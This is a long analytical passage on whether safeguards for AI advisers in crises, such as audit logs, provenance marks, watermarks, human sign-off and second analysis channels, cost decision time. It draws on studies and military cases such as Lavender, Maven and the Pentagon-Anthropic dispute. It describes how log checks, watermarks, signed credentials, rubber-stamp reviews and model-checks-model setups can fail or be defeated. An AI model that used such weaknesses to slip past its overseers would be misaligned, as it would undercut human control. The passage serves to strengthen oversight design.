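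In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested the cautious choice on a system that decides whether an AI agent may take an action. The system saves each decision before it answers, and refuses to answer if it cannot save. In 70 runs with nearly 156,000 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and filled up the system's components, and found no answered decision missing from the log. Shaw then let the database confirm a save before the data had reached the disk, and crashed it in five runs, which lost seven decisions that users had already received. Every hash chain still passed its check, because the lost entries were the newest and the rest of the chain was intact.

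Logging and provenance marking add only a short wait. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) reports times for the smallest operations, measured on small digital identity documents.

| Operation | Typical time, in milliseconds | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing a short record | 0.002 | *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* |
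| Signing it | 0.037 | the same |
| Adding an entry to a hash chain | 0.02 to 0.05 | Nakrani; Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Writing a signed record without waiting for the disk | 0.14 | Beshane |
| Writing the record and waiting for the disk | 4 to 32, depending on how many requests compete | Beshane |
| Checking the rules, saving the decision, then answering | 28 | Shaw |

These figures come from different machines, mostly single computers under artificial loads, so their rough size matters more than their exact values. Even 28 milliseconds, of which saving the record takes a little under half, is about a thousandth of one per cent of the forty minutes at the reef. Checks that designers often bundle with logging can take longer. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), scanning content before an agent acts adds about 8 milliseconds, and having a model review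 it adds another model call, which can take seconds.

The delay becomes noticeable if the adviser takes many steps and waits for the disk to record each one. A thousand steps at 16 milliseconds each would add 16 seconds. That would raise the DASH-2 software's time for its ten plans from eight seconds to 24, though it would matter little in a cabinet discussion. A designer can avoid most of the delay by writing the steps in the background and waiting once, just before the page appears.

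Broken storage is a bigger danger than slow storage. When Shaw filled the disk, the system kept working for a few seconds, then refused every request until someone freed some space. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction between the system and its database, with nearly thirty requests arriving a second, only about one in eight requests sent during the slowdown got an answer, because they were queuing for the log. Damaged networks and heavy use are both likely in a crisis, and the speed objection would be entirely right about an adviser that stopped answering because its log was full.

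Shaw's system has a setting that avoids this. If no answer comes within about two seconds, the user's software lets the action go ahead and writes a "gap marker" to its own disk, noting that the action ran without a recorded decision. In tests that disabled the database, the main service and the memory store in turn, every action that ran under this setting left either a normal record or a gap marker. An adviser cannot act without the minister, so showing the page with a note that the log is down seems the better default. The delay is then about two seconds at worst, and the investigator knows where the record is missing.

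The American missile-warning system has some of the shortest deadlines in government, yet it keeps a running record. Strategic Instruction 534-16 is a 2011 US Strategic Command manual on missile warning. The government released it with redactions in 2018 and may have replaced it since. The manual, as quoted by Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, calls "message tracking and journaling mechanisms" fundamental to the design of the computer system that combines sensor reports and distributes the result. Each report travels by two routes, a fast one for peacetime and a slower one more likely to survive an attack, and the computer has to recognise and discard the late copy. To do that it must track what has already arrived, so some of the record-keeping is part of delivering the warning.

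The designers of a missile-warning system put logging in the path of the warning, which makes it hard to argue that logging is too slow for a crisis. However, the quoted passage gives no timings, and a sensor message is far shorter than the material an AI adviser reads.

### Citations, signatures and watermarks

"Provenance marking" covers three different techniques. An analyst cites a source, a camera or editing program attaches a signed credential, and a language model can embed a statistical watermark in its word choice.

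Citations are the oldest form of provenance marking. In American intelligence, they are governed by two directives, ICD 203 on analytic standards and ICD 206 on sources, both of which the Federation of American Scientists dates to January 2015. ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires each numbered note to identify who produced the source, its date, its classification and how to find it. A description of the source's quality must appear in the note or the main text, so the reader can see when a claim rests on, say, one embassy contact who holds a grudge.

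ODNI has since extended the rules to AI. Federal News Network reports that a standard signed in December 2024 covers how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting and AI services. According to a summary by Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool much like a human source, so a citation should give details such as the model version, the prompt and the tool's known accuracy. ICD 505, signed in January 2025 and amended later, also applies outside formal reports. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, "such as through a watermark", unless operations, security or the protection of sources prevents it. The directive mostly exempts free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as the public.

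These rules may change because ODNI is drafting a new policy framework and standards, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The Senate's intelligence bill would set stricter rules for intelligence that could help select lethal targets. Each AI output would carry a label identifying the model, what it did and whom to ask about it, and the label would have to stay visible to everyone who later handled the data on an intelligence system.

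Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to write a citation. Under ICD 206, an agency may send out a report without full sourcing in an urgent crisis, provided it reissues the report with the sourcing within 30 days. ODNI probably would not have written that exception if citations never caused delays. An AI adviser can add citations as it writes, which removes the typing, but somebody still has to check that the cited cable supports the sentence.

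A signed credential is a label that shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since. A camera, for example, computes a hash of the picture and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The figures in *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* imply that signing a small identity document takes about 0.14 milliseconds in total, most of it spent putting the data into a standard form. A video takes longer because the computer has to hash every byte, but a phone clip should take no more than a second or so.

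The leading provenance standard, C2PA, comes from an industry coalition whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the National Security Agency, examined it closely and advise against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses. They describe how a photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid. The researchers also changed the location on a picture from a Google phone, and a checker displayed the false location without a warning. The system can also reject genuine images. One from Arizona's election office passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, though nobody had altered the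 file.

Even a perfect credential would describe only the history of a file. A camera can truthfully sign a film of actors.

A statistical watermark marks text through its word choices, so it needs no attached label. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, it should find about 100, give or take 7. The chance of finding 140 in such text is far below one in a million. Watermarking takes little computation compared with choosing each word, so the delay is slight.

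But the test needs a fair amount of text. In a 20-word sentence, the same 70 per cent would be 14 favoured words, and unmarked text reaches that by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Translation or heavy rewording can remove the pattern. A watermark also appears only if whoever runs the model adds it, and a hostile government forging a document will not. For text that a government's own adviser wrote, a visible line reading "AI translation" serves most of the same purpose.

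### What a mark costs the people who use it

A single-line label takes only seconds to read, but labels on each of thirty sentences, at three seconds apiece, take a minute and a half, and a tired minister will probably start to skip them. The Senate's intelligence bill limits a similar burden in human analysis. It would require a dedicated section explaining an assessment's sources and uncertainties, except in products of under 300 words and in the President's Daily Brief, although its basic sourcing standards would still apply to both.

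Much longer delays come from rules about what to do when a mark is missing. Suppose only two of the eleven reports at the reef carry valid signatures, and a rule requires an officer to verify every unsigned report before the minister sees it. At six minutes each, the other nine take 54 minutes, but the window closes after 40. Most of the nine are probably genuine, since embassies and sailors have radioed unsigned reports for a century. A government could avoid the 54-minute delay by dropping the rule and keeping the marks, which the software added in under a second.

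Marks can also be lost when a report is copied to a lower classification level. Under ICD 206, an agency preparing a less secret copy must alter or remove sourcing details where necessary, and ICD 505 lets agencies leave out the AI label for security reasons. An allied officer who receives the copy cannot tell whether the label was removed or no AI was involved. If the officer wrongly assumes no AI was involved, the ally may count the AI adviser's translation as human confirmation of its own. If the officer asks, the answer must pass through the same security review. A standard phrase such as "origin withheld" would take almost no time to add and would at least prevent the wrong assumption.

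A different marking rule in ICD 505 could cause more delay. If an AI system might reveal secrets it has been exposed to, its output takes the highest classification of anything in that exposure, unless staff can justify a lower one under existing guidance. At the reef, a summary of radio calls and social media posts could be marked top secret because the adviser had processed a top-secret file the day before. The duty officer then could not send the summary to the patrol ship until someone had reviewed the marking.

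The effect of logging on candour is the hardest to estimate. An official who knows that the log keeps every prompt may hesitate to ask the adviser how a blockade would go, in case the question leaks or turns up in an inquiry. Some will phone a friend instead, which takes longer and leaves no record. It is unclear how common this would be, and a log can also embolden people, since an adviser who warned against the destroyer has proof of it. Encryption may ease officials' worries. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive just three keys. They concede that a court order for a batch's master key would open every entry in it. Officials' trust in the log will therefore depend on law as well as software, and before a crisis a government would need to settle who may read the log and when.

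### A forged video at minute twenty

In the reef example on a bad night, the timetable is the same as before. The adviser's page is ready at minute 0, the minister joins the secure line at minute 20, and the order is due out at minute 30, ten minutes before the window closes. This time, the minister joins with three advisers.

A forged video reaches the meeting just as the minister joins. It appears to show the rival's crew firing on sailors in the water. An analyst needs 18 minutes to check it because the ship has to answer a radio call. All durations in this example are invented.

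| Step | No marking | Marked, and the meeting sets the video aside | Marked, and the meeting waits for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the video | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Read "no verifiable origin" | none | 10 sec | 10 sec |
| Argue about whether it is real | 5 min | 1 min | none |
| Wait for the analyst | 18 min | none | 18 min |
| Think and decide | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Order goes out | minute 55 | about minute 33 | about minute 50 |

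Marking takes ten seconds in both marked cases, but one meets the deadline and the other finishes 17 minutes later and misses it. The difference comes entirely from what the people in the meeting do after reading the label.

The meeting can be even faster without provenance marking. If nobody doubts the video, the minister watches it, thinks for ten minutes and sends the destroyer at minute 32. Judged by speed alone, this would be the best result so far, but the minister has responded to a shooting that never happened.

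A disciplined chair could achieve most of the time saving in the middle column without any marking, by announcing that the meeting will disregard any video nobody has confirmed. The label makes that rule easier to apply, because people can point to it instead of their own suspicion. Marking can also speed up the use of a genuine video, which the rule can't. If the patrol aircraft filmed a real shooting and the film's signature is valid, the minister can use it at once and decide by about minute 32. If the aircraft's credential has expired, the true film gets the same "no verifiable origin" label as the forgery, and a meeting that sets such videos aside will ignore a real shooting. A forger with a stolen signing key could give a fake a valid signature, like the one on the Nikon image, and the meeting would trust the fake more because of it.

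A meeting that waits for the check can lose little time if the check starts early. Suppose the video arrives at minute 5, while the duty officer is still trying to reach the minister, and the software alerts the analyst as soon as it finds no valid signature. The 18-minute check then starts before the call and finishes at minute 23. The minister has watched the video by minute 22, waits one minute for the result, and gives the order at minute 33, knowing that the video is a fake.

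## Human sign-off

In every version of the reef timetable, the minister gives the order whether or not a law requires it, so a rule requiring human sign-off might add no steps or time. Most decisions that leaders make with an AI adviser's help also already have a human giving the order.

Human sign-off slows a decision when a rule requires more than the approval a leader would give anyway. People use the term "human sign-off" for at least four different rules. The times below are rough estimates.

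| Rule | What it requires | Time it takes | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second keystroke | The same operator acts twice before a message or order goes out | 1 or 2 seconds | A slip of the hand |
| Reviewed approval | A named person examines the evidence, then approves or refuses | Minutes to hours | Mistakes in the evidence or the reasoning |
| Two-person agreement | Two people must both approve | Seconds if both are on duty and only confirm, minutes or more if both examine the evidence | One person's mistake, panic or bad intent |
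| Outside permission | Someone outside the chain of command, such as an ally or a supplier, must agree | Minutes to days, or no answer at all | Acts that everyone in the chain of command would allow |

A second keystroke always adds to the total decision time because it is the last step before the order goes out, but it is so short that the delay rarely matters.

In a reviewed approval, the signature has to come last, but the review can happen while other steps are under way, as the linguist's check did. Suppose a rule requires the duty officer at the reef to spend eight extra minutes comparing the adviser's page with the original reports. If the officer must also call the minister, the order goes out at minute 38 instead of minute 30, but if a colleague makes the call, it still goes out at minute 30.

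Two reviewers delay a decision less if they work at the same time than if one waits for the other. Suppose each review is equally likely to take five minutes or fifteen, for an average of ten. Two reviews take twenty minutes on average if done one after the other. If done at the same time, they take only as long as the slower one, which is fifteen minutes three times out of four, so the average is twelve and a half.

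Permission from outside the government is the hardest to plan for, since the government doesn't control how long it takes. An ally's foreign minister may be asleep or may want to consult a lawyer.

### Pressing the button twice

American missile warning has an example of the second keystroke and a rule for dropping it. The rule applies to units that warn forces in a particular region, such as the Gulf or Korea, about shorter-range missiles. According to SI 534-16, the 2011 manual on missile warning, commanders in these regions chose a strategy of "assured" warning. They accept more false reports to get the fastest possible warning, because the missiles arrive so soon.

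In peacetime, an operator in one of these units must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. According to the manual, this is meant to reduce "the potential for inadvertent releases". In a crisis or a war, the site commander may switch to a single action. Hayes warns readers not to confuse the two-action requirement with a two-person rule, since one operator performs both actions and nobody else has to agree.

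Removing the check saves only a second or two per report, but the seconds add up if many missiles come at once. An operator who needs two extra seconds for each of sixty reports will send the last one two minutes late, and the soldiers it concerns may have only a few minutes to take cover. Although the check is removed just when a false report could do the most harm, the units can correct a mistake. A unit that releases a false report must immediately send a cancellation and announce it on a voice conference, and a central missile warning center separately works out whether each event is real.

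The waiver has a drawback. A cancellation helps only if it arrives before somebody acts on the report, and people under fire act quickly. Still, the second press would not catch an operator who had misread the screen, because that operator would press twice.

So speed has already taken priority over the quickest form of sign-off, at least in the 2011 rules for regional warning. The manual specifies in advance which step can be skipped, in what circumstances and on whose authority, so operators don't have to debate it while missiles are in the air.

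### Quick approval and careful approval

Human sign-off takes a few seconds when the reviewer only confirms that a recommendation has arrived, but it then stops few bad recommendations. Examining the evidence can stop many more, but takes minutes or hours. Governments would like the protection of a careful review at the speed of a quick one. Both kinds of review look the same in the log, which shows a name and a time. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes the person who merely confirms as "structurally present but functionally absent".

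Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability deserves. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm went off. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first identified aircraft on their own, then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answers, so the researchers could see the effect of the advice.

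In the survey, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this excess levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and how competent the aid was said to be. A minister who has had one enthusiastic briefing on AI may therefore be a worse reviewer than a colleague who has had none. This is a guess, because the survey covered members of the public who had no crisis to manage and nothing to lose.

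Military training may reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias. But they were 45 per cent of those invited, and they were students, not serving officers. The researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The typical cadet also finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, with no time pressure from an enemy. Horowitz and Kahn report that earlier research links time pressure to more automation bias.

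People can become worse at reviewing an AI adviser's output when the adviser is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If the duty officer has checked two hundred translations and found every one correct, they will probably only glance at the next. A more reliable adviser makes fewer mistakes, but the officer is less likely to catch those that remain.

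Operators also have a career incentive to accept the AI's recommendation. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) note that an operator who wrongly overrides the AI will take the blame personally, whereas one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI.

A person who must sign off on a system's output can stop its mistakes, but can also trust it too readily or overrule it when it is right. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the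 aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Getting reviewers to think

Several experiments suggest that the protection provided by each minute of human review depends heavily on what the reviewer sees and in what order.

The evidence that explanations help people check AI advice is poor. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of how to help people check AI, raters labelled items with different kinds of assistance from a model. When the model was wrong, showing its judgment together with its evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct label by a little over half compared with no help. A rater who would have got 70 per cent of those items right alone would get about 52 per cent right with this assistance. Showing only the judgment had a smaller effect that could have been chance, so a wrong answer seems to be more dangerous when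 it comes with a good argument.

Explanations can also slow decisions without improving them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model changed how much people relied on its predictions, but not how accurate their decisions were. People given the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, although times varied a lot. Timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the full delay was longer. If a minister spends four minutes on a recommendation, an official can't tell from the time alone whether the minister was checking it or being persuaded by it.

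*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less discouraging results, from 122 difficult items where confidence was low. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The paper interprets the gap as a sign of over-reliance. That may be so, but people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they would have unaided, though they also didn't catch significantly more of them. The gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

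A more promising idea is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by hiding a program's recommendation until the user has entered their own. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. They helped most among people who already enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it, so a ministry that chooses a version by surveying staff preferences could easily buy the one they perform worse with.

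Talbert proposes several measures of this kind for military targeting:

- The system shows its recommendation but hides its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment.
- The decision-maker states in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now, and holds off if no plain reason comes to mind.
- Questioning a target takes no more clicks than approving it.
- Where staffing allows, the person who finds a target is not the person who authorises the strike.

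The sentence would take perhaps fifteen seconds to say aloud, and the hidden score would add a few more. The minister in the reef case could easily spare that time. The last measure needs another trained person, which is a bigger burden than the time it takes. Talbert concedes that people under pressure will find ways around these steps or learn to recite an acceptable sentence without thinking.

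Talbert also warns that an AI system may filter out alternatives before anyone sees them, so the commander approves the only target on the screen. Requiring human approval at the end can't solve this problem. It differs from automation bias, where people see the alternatives but give them too little weight. At the reef, the adviser listed four responses. If it had left out a fifth, such as asking a neutral coastguard to collect the damaged boat, the minister could have studied the page for an hour without learning that the option existed. Talbert would require the system to show competing options and uncertainty. The software can add these as it writes the page, but the longer page takes more time to read.

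### Twenty seconds a target

The most widely quoted figure for how long people spend reviewing AI advice comes from the war in Gaza, and it is disputed. Amoroso and colleagues draw on reports in the magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied on anonymous Israeli sources. One source said staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that marked suspected militants, and normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing. The check was meant to confirm that the person was male. The system reportedly marked the wrong person in about 10 per cent of cases.

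Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The 20-second figure is one person's description of normal practice, and nobody has published timings that would settle the matter. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision was where commanders set the threshold, before any reviewer saw a name. A stricter threshold would have kept many of the doubtful names off the list, though a longer look at each name might also have caught some errors.

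If the reports are right, the check also shows how little a quick approval can cover. Confirming that the person marked is a man catches the cases in which the system marked a woman, but it misses every man the system marked wrongly.

On this account, the time pressure came mainly from the organisation itself, not from the enemy. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish natural scarcity of time, as when a missile is already on its way, from scarcity that an organisation creates. According to the reports, automation raised the output of Israel's targeting staff from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

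At 20 seconds each, one reviewer can check a hundred targets in 33 minutes. At ten minutes each, the same work takes nearly 17 hours, which three officers could cover in shifts of just under six hours. (The figures of 100 targets a day and 20 seconds per target come from separate reports, so this is only a rough illustration.) A large army at war could probably find three officers. Some targets move, and a ten-minute review could lose one. For the rest, the choice between a 20-second and a ten-minute review was mostly about staffing, and the objection that review is too slow is much weaker when a government can remove the delay by assigning more people.

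### The war with Iran

American forces used AI on a larger scale against Iran in 2026. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps staff find and select targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before Maven. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*.

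A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer. Ten approvers working in parallel around the clock could have given each target more than 14 minutes. Planners may also have examined many of the targets weeks earlier, since sites such as radar stations don't move. A review finished before the war starts adds no time to a strike, but the target may have changed since.

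The number of reviewers matters as much as the number of targets. Kahn and colleagues describe how, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff. If some of those staff used to check each other's work, cutting them also removed some review, and that loss would have gone unrecorded under any sign-off rule.

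Officials insist that people remained in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in remarks reported by DefenseScoop that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Defense One (2026) describes a targeting process with several human steps, including a lawyer's advice to the commander on the consequences of a strike, and department policy requires people to select every target.

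During the campaign American forces also struck a girls' school by accident. Defense One concludes that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate its steps. That is plausible, but a single strike cannot establish it, because an outdated map or a careless analyst could cause the same mistake at any speed. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* is more cautious and says the degree of human oversight of AI functions in Iran "remains unclear".

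The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, including speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), they said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene. None of the five represented the Defense Department, which would presumably have described the process differently. But their warning and Cooper's assurance can both be true, because a person can make every final decision and still have too little time to make it well.

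### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay for operational need, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming munitions.

The number comes partly from studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the road, and their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds. For an upper limit, the proposal cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder for soldiers to tell friend from foe. That evidence fits less well, because the soldiers were working from old data rather than taking ten more seconds to think about current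 data.

Five seconds is certainly short, adding up to 83 minutes for one person who approves a thousand targets in a day. But judging whether the building in a picture is still a barracks is harder than noticing a lorry while driving. Critics of Lavender called 20 seconds a rubber stamp, and that is four times the proposed minimum. The group describes its figure as a minimum that commanders can build on, and says it would not by itself have prevented the Patriot accidents. Such a short delay would mainly stop software from firing before anyone could react. It would help an operator stop an obvious mistake but would do little about a subtle one.

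### Ninety seconds and a phone call

The best-known story about sign-off and speed concerns a hypothetical missile attack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was negotiating with Anthropic over military use of its AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would let Claude help shoot down missiles heading for the United States.

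The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about Amodei's reply. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), Michael recalled the answer as "maybe that's an exception, but just call me every time" and said that twenty people in the room could confirm it. An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence and similar uses.

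The details also differ between accounts. Albergotti dates the exchange to early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* quotes a defense official who placed it in January and described an intercontinental ballistic missile. With up to half an hour of warning, a phone call would be possible, though still a terrible plan, but Michael's later versions allow 90 seconds.

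Ninety seconds is too short to phone for outside permission during an attack. If dialling takes 10 seconds, getting an answer 15 and explaining the situation 30, only 35 seconds remain for an executive to decide and for the interceptor to reach its target. At three in the morning, the call may go unanswered. Anthropic's denial suggests that the company sees this problem too.

Reviewed approval of each shot does little better. Michael argued, in podcast remarks reported by The Republic, that a human operator might be unable to tell "with their own eyes" what the defence was aiming at. The 90 seconds would allow a second keystroke or confirmation by two operators at adjacent consoles, but not a check of what they were confirming. Human judgment is useful earlier, when a commander studies the system's test results and the state of the crisis, decides that it may fire at incoming missiles by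 itself, and switches it on. That approval can take a week because it happens before the 90 seconds begin.

Michael's hypothetical is about software that fires a weapon at an object about to hit something. It does not apply to the minister at the reef, who has forty minutes and will decide in person anyway, or to most of an AI adviser's work. People who cite it against sign-off in general are treating decisions that allow far more time as if they were equally urgent.

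Both sides say they got as far as agreeing on exceptions in advance for missile defence, which looks like a complete answer for that case. In the podcast, Michael said that Anthropic had offered an exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm attacking a base. He objected to the method because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next twenty years. He also told Pirate Wires that he couldn't know every exception for a department of three million people. So the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use".

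This argument is much better than the one about the phone call. A list of exceptions covers only the cases people thought of, and an enemy will look for the others. Negotiators can reduce the problem by exempting whole classes, as the five-second proposal does when it separates incoming munitions from attacks on "people or platforms". Some cases are still hard to classify. An attack drone circling a base is a munition if it is about to dive and a platform if it is only filming, and the defending crew may not know which until it dives.

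The most important question is who decides whether an exception applies. If the supplier decides, the commander still has to wait for the supplier, as with the phone call. Letting the commander decide and report afterwards removes the delay but also much of the protection, because a commander who wants to avoid the rule can call the case urgent. SI 534-16 allows that risk for a keystroke, where little is at stake. For the power to kill without review, a legislature might want narrower classes of exception and a prompt review of every use after the crisis, which would not delay decisions during it.

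Michael also feared that Anthropic might withdraw the software or add a restriction in the middle of an operation, and no list of exceptions would remove that worry. He said the company had implied as much after the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an account Anthropic also called false. Whatever was said, a supplier that can switch a system off can cause an unlimited delay. A fixed ban written into a contract may deprive the military of a capability, but it doesn't delay decisions, because the commander knows the answer beforehand and doesn't have to ask.

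The Pentagon and Anthropic never reached agreement. In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut it off from defense work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. By Michael's account, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms. Under those terms, a commander with 90 seconds doesn't need to call anyone outside the government, and any limit on what the software may do without a person's approval has to come from the law or the Pentagon.

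## Independent analysis channels

A minister who signs off on advice usually can't catch mistakes that aren't visible in the text, such as a mistranslated verb in one of the reef reports. A second assessment of the same question gives the minister something to compare the advice with.

Two analysis channels are independent if no single fault can corrupt both, which requires separate data, methods and people. Few pairs meet all three requirements, and what they share determines which mistakes go undetected.

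| Second channel at the reef | What it shares with the adviser | Mistake it could catch | Mistake it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model, reading the summary | Nearly everything | A contradiction within the summary | The mistranslated verb |
| Another company's model, reading the eleven reports | The reports, and probably much of the training data | A mistranslation peculiar to the first model | A false report from the ship |
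| A linguist with the original recordings | The recordings | Any mistranslation | A sailor on the recording who is mistaken |
| An analyst watching the aircraft's video | Very little | A false report about which vessel turned | Anything that happened outside the frame |

### The time two channels take

If one channel takes t₁ minutes and the other t₂, running them one after the other takes t₁ + t₂. Running them at the same time takes as long as the slower one, plus the time r that someone needs to compare and reconcile the results:

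time in parallel = max(t₁, t₂) + r

Two human teams that need 15 and 18 minutes take 33 minutes in sequence, or 18 plus r minutes in parallel. If an AI adviser replaces the first team and finishes in one minute, the sequence takes 19 minutes and working in parallel still takes 18 plus r, so it saves at most one minute. A government saves time mainly by letting the duty officer phone the minister while the human team works.

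Most of the delay comes from disagreement. When the channels agree, comparing them might take 30 seconds. When they disagree, someone has to replay the recording or radio the ship, which might take 15 minutes. If they disagree in one case out of ten, r averages just under two minutes. But in any one case the minister waits either 30 seconds or 15 minutes, and the longer wait may use up the decision window.

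On that tenth night at least one channel is wrong, so this is also when the government most needs the second one. The government can limit the delay by deciding in advance what to do if the disagreement remains at a set time. At the reef, the minister might choose an option that makes sense under either channel's analysis, such as sending a rescue vessel and holding the destroyer back.

### The value of separate errors

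Suppose each of two channels answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the rival's cutter turned first, and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose half of each channel's errors come from a shared cause, such as a false report that both rely on. The shared cause misleads both channels in 2.5 per cent of cases. In the other 97.5 per cent, each channel must err by itself about 2.56 per cent of the time to bring its total to 5 per cent. The chance that both are wrong is therefore

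0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0256² ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 per cent, ten times the figure for independent errors.

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels wrong | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Channels disagree | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Answer wrong when they agree | 0.28% | 2.7% |

The pair with shared errors disagrees only about half as often, so it causes about half as much delay, and staff would probably prefer it. But it also lets through ten times as many mistakes, and an official who compared the two arrangements only by speed or number of alarms would still choose it.

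### One model checking another

The cheapest second channel is another language model. It takes seconds and never sleeps, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this risk. If two models have the same error rate p, it simplifies to

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

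where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. Gorbett and colleagues gave true and false claims to 15 models that anyone can download, and the correlation between the models' written answers averaged 0.25. At that correlation, two models that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time would both be wrong about 1.4 per cent of the time. The second model would expose about seven in ten of the first one's mistakes. That is well worth a few seconds, though independent errors would raise it to nineteen in twenty.

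Choosing a second model from a different family (roughly, from a different developer) helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, mixing families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a government would learn more by testing particular pairs than by looking at who made them.

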